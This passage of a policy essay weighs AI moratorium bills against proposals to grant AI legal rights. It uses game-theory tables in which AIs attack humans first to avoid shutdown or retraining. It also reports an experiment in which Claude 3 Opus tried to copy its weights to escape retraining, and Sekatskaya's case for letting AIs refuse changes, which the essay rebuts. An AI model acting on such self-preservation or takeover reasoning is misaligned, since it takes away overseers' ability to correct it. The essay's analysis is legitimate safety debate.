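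But a president could end the pause quickly by appointing someone who would publish weak rules, or prolong it by appointing nobody. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide any cases. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has a similar weakness. It would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" from AI. Congress could argue that almost any AI law met this condition, or it could fail to pass one for decades.

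Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they regulate. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a control system that officials had not properly understood pushed the planes' noses down. America's nuclear regulator, by contrast, has a reputation for strictness. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though partly because hardly anyone applied.

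Approving each system separately is still the best way to end restrictions on limited AI, because a program that designs drugs then doesn't have to wait until everyone agrees about superintelligence. But the decision whether to allow superintelligence at all needs the legislature as well as an official.

### Why humans and AI might both attack

In their article on AI rights, Salib and Goldstein consider what the law could do if someone builds misaligned AI anyway. AI systems are currently their owners' property. Suppose a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would by 80%. The owner will want to switch the first system off, and the authorities will help if it resists, so the system has a reason to attack first.

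They model this as a game between humans and AIs. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. To ignore is to pursue one's own goals and leave the other side alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

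If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

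A legal right not to be deleted might seem the obvious remedy. Humans could then still exploit AIs by making them work for human goals, but could no longer destroy them:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Now the AIs obey, since 1,500 is better than 1,000, and humans exploit them, since 3,500 is better than 3,000. The law has in effect moved an amount T, here 1,500, from humans to AIs. T has to be more than 1,000, or the AIs will attack, and it has to leave humans with more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to humans before the transfer, any T between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If it were worth only 3,999, T would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible, so no such right could keep the peace. The right also creates a perverse incentive, because the AIs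 would do better by attacking if humans grew kinder and left them alone.

### How trade is meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. They could make small deals, though, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. These are the payoffs from one deal, with the buyer's first:

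| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the goods | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract each side does better by cheating. With one, the victim can sue, so both do better by performing. A single deal is worth only 3, much less than a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again the next day. After 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, and the larger game looks like this:

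| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is a stag hunt, like the game between two states, so each side will trade only if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

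The game overstates how safe trade is. Salib and Goldstein count an attacker's payoff as 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned by trading, but an AI that traded for ten years and then won a war would probably keep its savings. In a shorter version in their appendix, each round of trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so three rounds of trade are worth 12, more than an attack. But an AI that kept the 8 it earned in the first two rounds and attacked in the third would have 18. To have a reason to keep the peace, it therefore needs to expect enough trade in the future, regardless of how much it has traded in the past.

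That future is also uncertain. Salib and Goldstein ignore this for simplicity and say that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more of them were needed. But if there is a chance s after each deal that trade will stop, all the deals together are worth on average

3 / s

which is more than 5,000 only if s is below 0.06%. Above that, no number of deals is enough. If the two sides traded once a day, the limit would be about a 20% chance each year that trade stops. An AI that expected the next government to cancel its rights might well put the chance higher. Thousands of deals a day would make the limit much easier to meet, so the argument depends on how much AIs and humans really have to offer each other.

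### Hume on the strong and the weak

Hume raised a deeper difficulty in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. In his view, rules of justice exist because people who can hurt or help one another all gain by keeping them. If AI became far stronger than people, humans would be in the position of those creatures and might hope for kindness but could not enforce their contracts.

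Salib and Goldstein's first reply is that wars are costly even for the winner. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of what both sides want and that each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40% from fighting, so any deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both. This reply still works if the AI is stronger, but the terms get worse for humans. With a 99% chance of victory, the AI expects about 79% from war, so humans can get at most 21% in a deal. If the AI could also win while destroying only 1%, humans could get no more than 2%. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but most people would hardly call those deals fair.

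Their second reply is that the strong can gain by trading with the weak even if the strong are better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do them, because she can bill $500 in that time. A superhuman AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might likewise hire people to look after its computers so that it could keep its chips working on primes.

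This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would solve the shortage instead, for example by building fusion reactors.

The history of the Cherokee shows why this condition matters. British colonists in the 18th century wanted deerskins and needed Cherokee hunters to supply them, but later settlers wanted the land. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. In 1838 soldiers began forcing them west anyway, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died. Treaties and courts gave the Cherokee little protection once the stronger side wanted the land they lived on.

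Salib and Goldstein concede that granting rights would not protect humanity if the first AIs considered for them could defeat us with almost no losses. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They intend their proposal for AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side, and argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it had nothing to lose by fighting humans and nothing to gain by trading with them.

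They also admit that rights could make such an AI more dangerous by letting it grow rich, buy more computing power and attack later with better odds. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or gaining political influence. Humans could also build an imperfect off switch, or a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. These precautions are sensible, but they are meant to preserve the rough equality that Hume thought justice needed, partly by limiting how powerful AI may become, so they don't refute him.

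### Sekatskaya's case against a freeze

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya also proposes a contract with AI, but she expects it to hold even with superintelligence. She compares it with freezing development and with containment, which means controlling AI through technical means and the threat of retraining or deletion.

She grants that a permanent, universal freeze would be "the only absolute guarantee" against destruction by superintelligence, but she rejects it because she thinks nobody could enforce it without a world government. In March 2023 many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no pause followed. Heads of AI companies have since proposed slowing down, but not stopping. Military and political leaders expect their rivals to build superintelligence if they don't.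 She therefore sees "virtually no chance" of a freeze by consensus.

The failed letter is weak evidence against a freeze, because it had no inspectors or penalties and relied on companies to give up their lead voluntarily. Sekatskaya doesn't discuss a treaty that would require counting chips. Her proposal would be at least as hard to agree on. Companies would have to give up ownership of their most valuable products, and a country that refused to grant the rights could go on using its AIs as it liked. If rivalry between states is enough to defeat a freeze, it should count against her contract too.

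She rejects containment because she thinks it teaches AI to deceive. She cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of the company's reach in 35 to 80% of trials in one setting, and in 0.5% when it had no information about new training. In the reasoning she quotes, the model was trying to protect its concern for animals from retraining, so banning only deletion wouldn't remove that motive.

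Sekatskaya would make deleting such an AI a crime and give it inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs. She would also give it the right to change itself and to refuse changes by others. Salib and Goldstein warn against a right to self-improvement, because an AI that suddenly became much stronger would have less reason to keep the bargain. They are right, and people who could not retrain an AI without its consent would also have no way to correct one whose goals were wrong.

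Her answer to Hume's problem is that there would be many AIs, and they would join humans in stopping any one of them that tried to take over. She adds that they would probably want more than paperclips, because they would have learned from human culture. They would also depend on people to run power grids and chip factories, which a war would put at risk.

The first point shows why AIs might keep agreements with one another, but not why they would include humans in them. In 1884 and 1885 European governments met in Berlin, without any African rulers, and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa so that they wouldn't fight each other over it. AIs could likewise divide up the world's resources peacefully without asking people. AIs' dependence on human workers might not last either, since Sekatskaya accepts that robots could eventually do all the physical work.

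Sekatskaya's best reply doesn't rely on equal strength. She imagines a pill that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Anyone who cares about babies now would refuse it, even for a reward. An AI that really cared about people might likewise refuse to delete that concern after it no longer needed them. This is close to the kindness that Hume thought the strong owe the weak. But this reply relies on the AI's character more than on the contract, and people would have to know that character before they gave up the power to change it. Sekatskaya admits that her contract can't guarantee peace.

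### Whether a ban and a contract can be combined

Salib and Goldstein write that a legal ban on dangerous AI until researchers can make it safe "might be wise, if feasible", and they propose AI rights as a plan for a world in which development continues. A country could therefore forbid superintelligence and give limited rights to the weaker systems it allows. If someone broke the ban, people could at least offer the AI rights, rather than only threaten to destroy it.

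The details would need care. The Sanders–Casar bill would have its new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, while Sekatskaya would treat destroying one as a crime. The British draft lists acquiring money as a dangerous skill, but an AI with property rights would need that skill. Inalienable control over computing power could itself amount to a takeover if AIs gained so much that humans could no longer take it back.

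Salib and Goldstein's version is easier to combine with the takeover rule, because they expect people to override AI rights if an AI does something terrible. But an AI that knows this has less reason to trust the bargain. Keeping the rights reversible is still safer while nobody can tell what an AI really wants.

A country that starts with a ban can grant AIs more rights later, as it learns which systems keep their promises. Imposing a ban after granting broad rights would be much harder. By then AIs might own data centres, employ people and have lawyers. Taking all that away would be an attack in Salib and Goldstein's sense, and AIs that saw it coming would have a reason to strike first.
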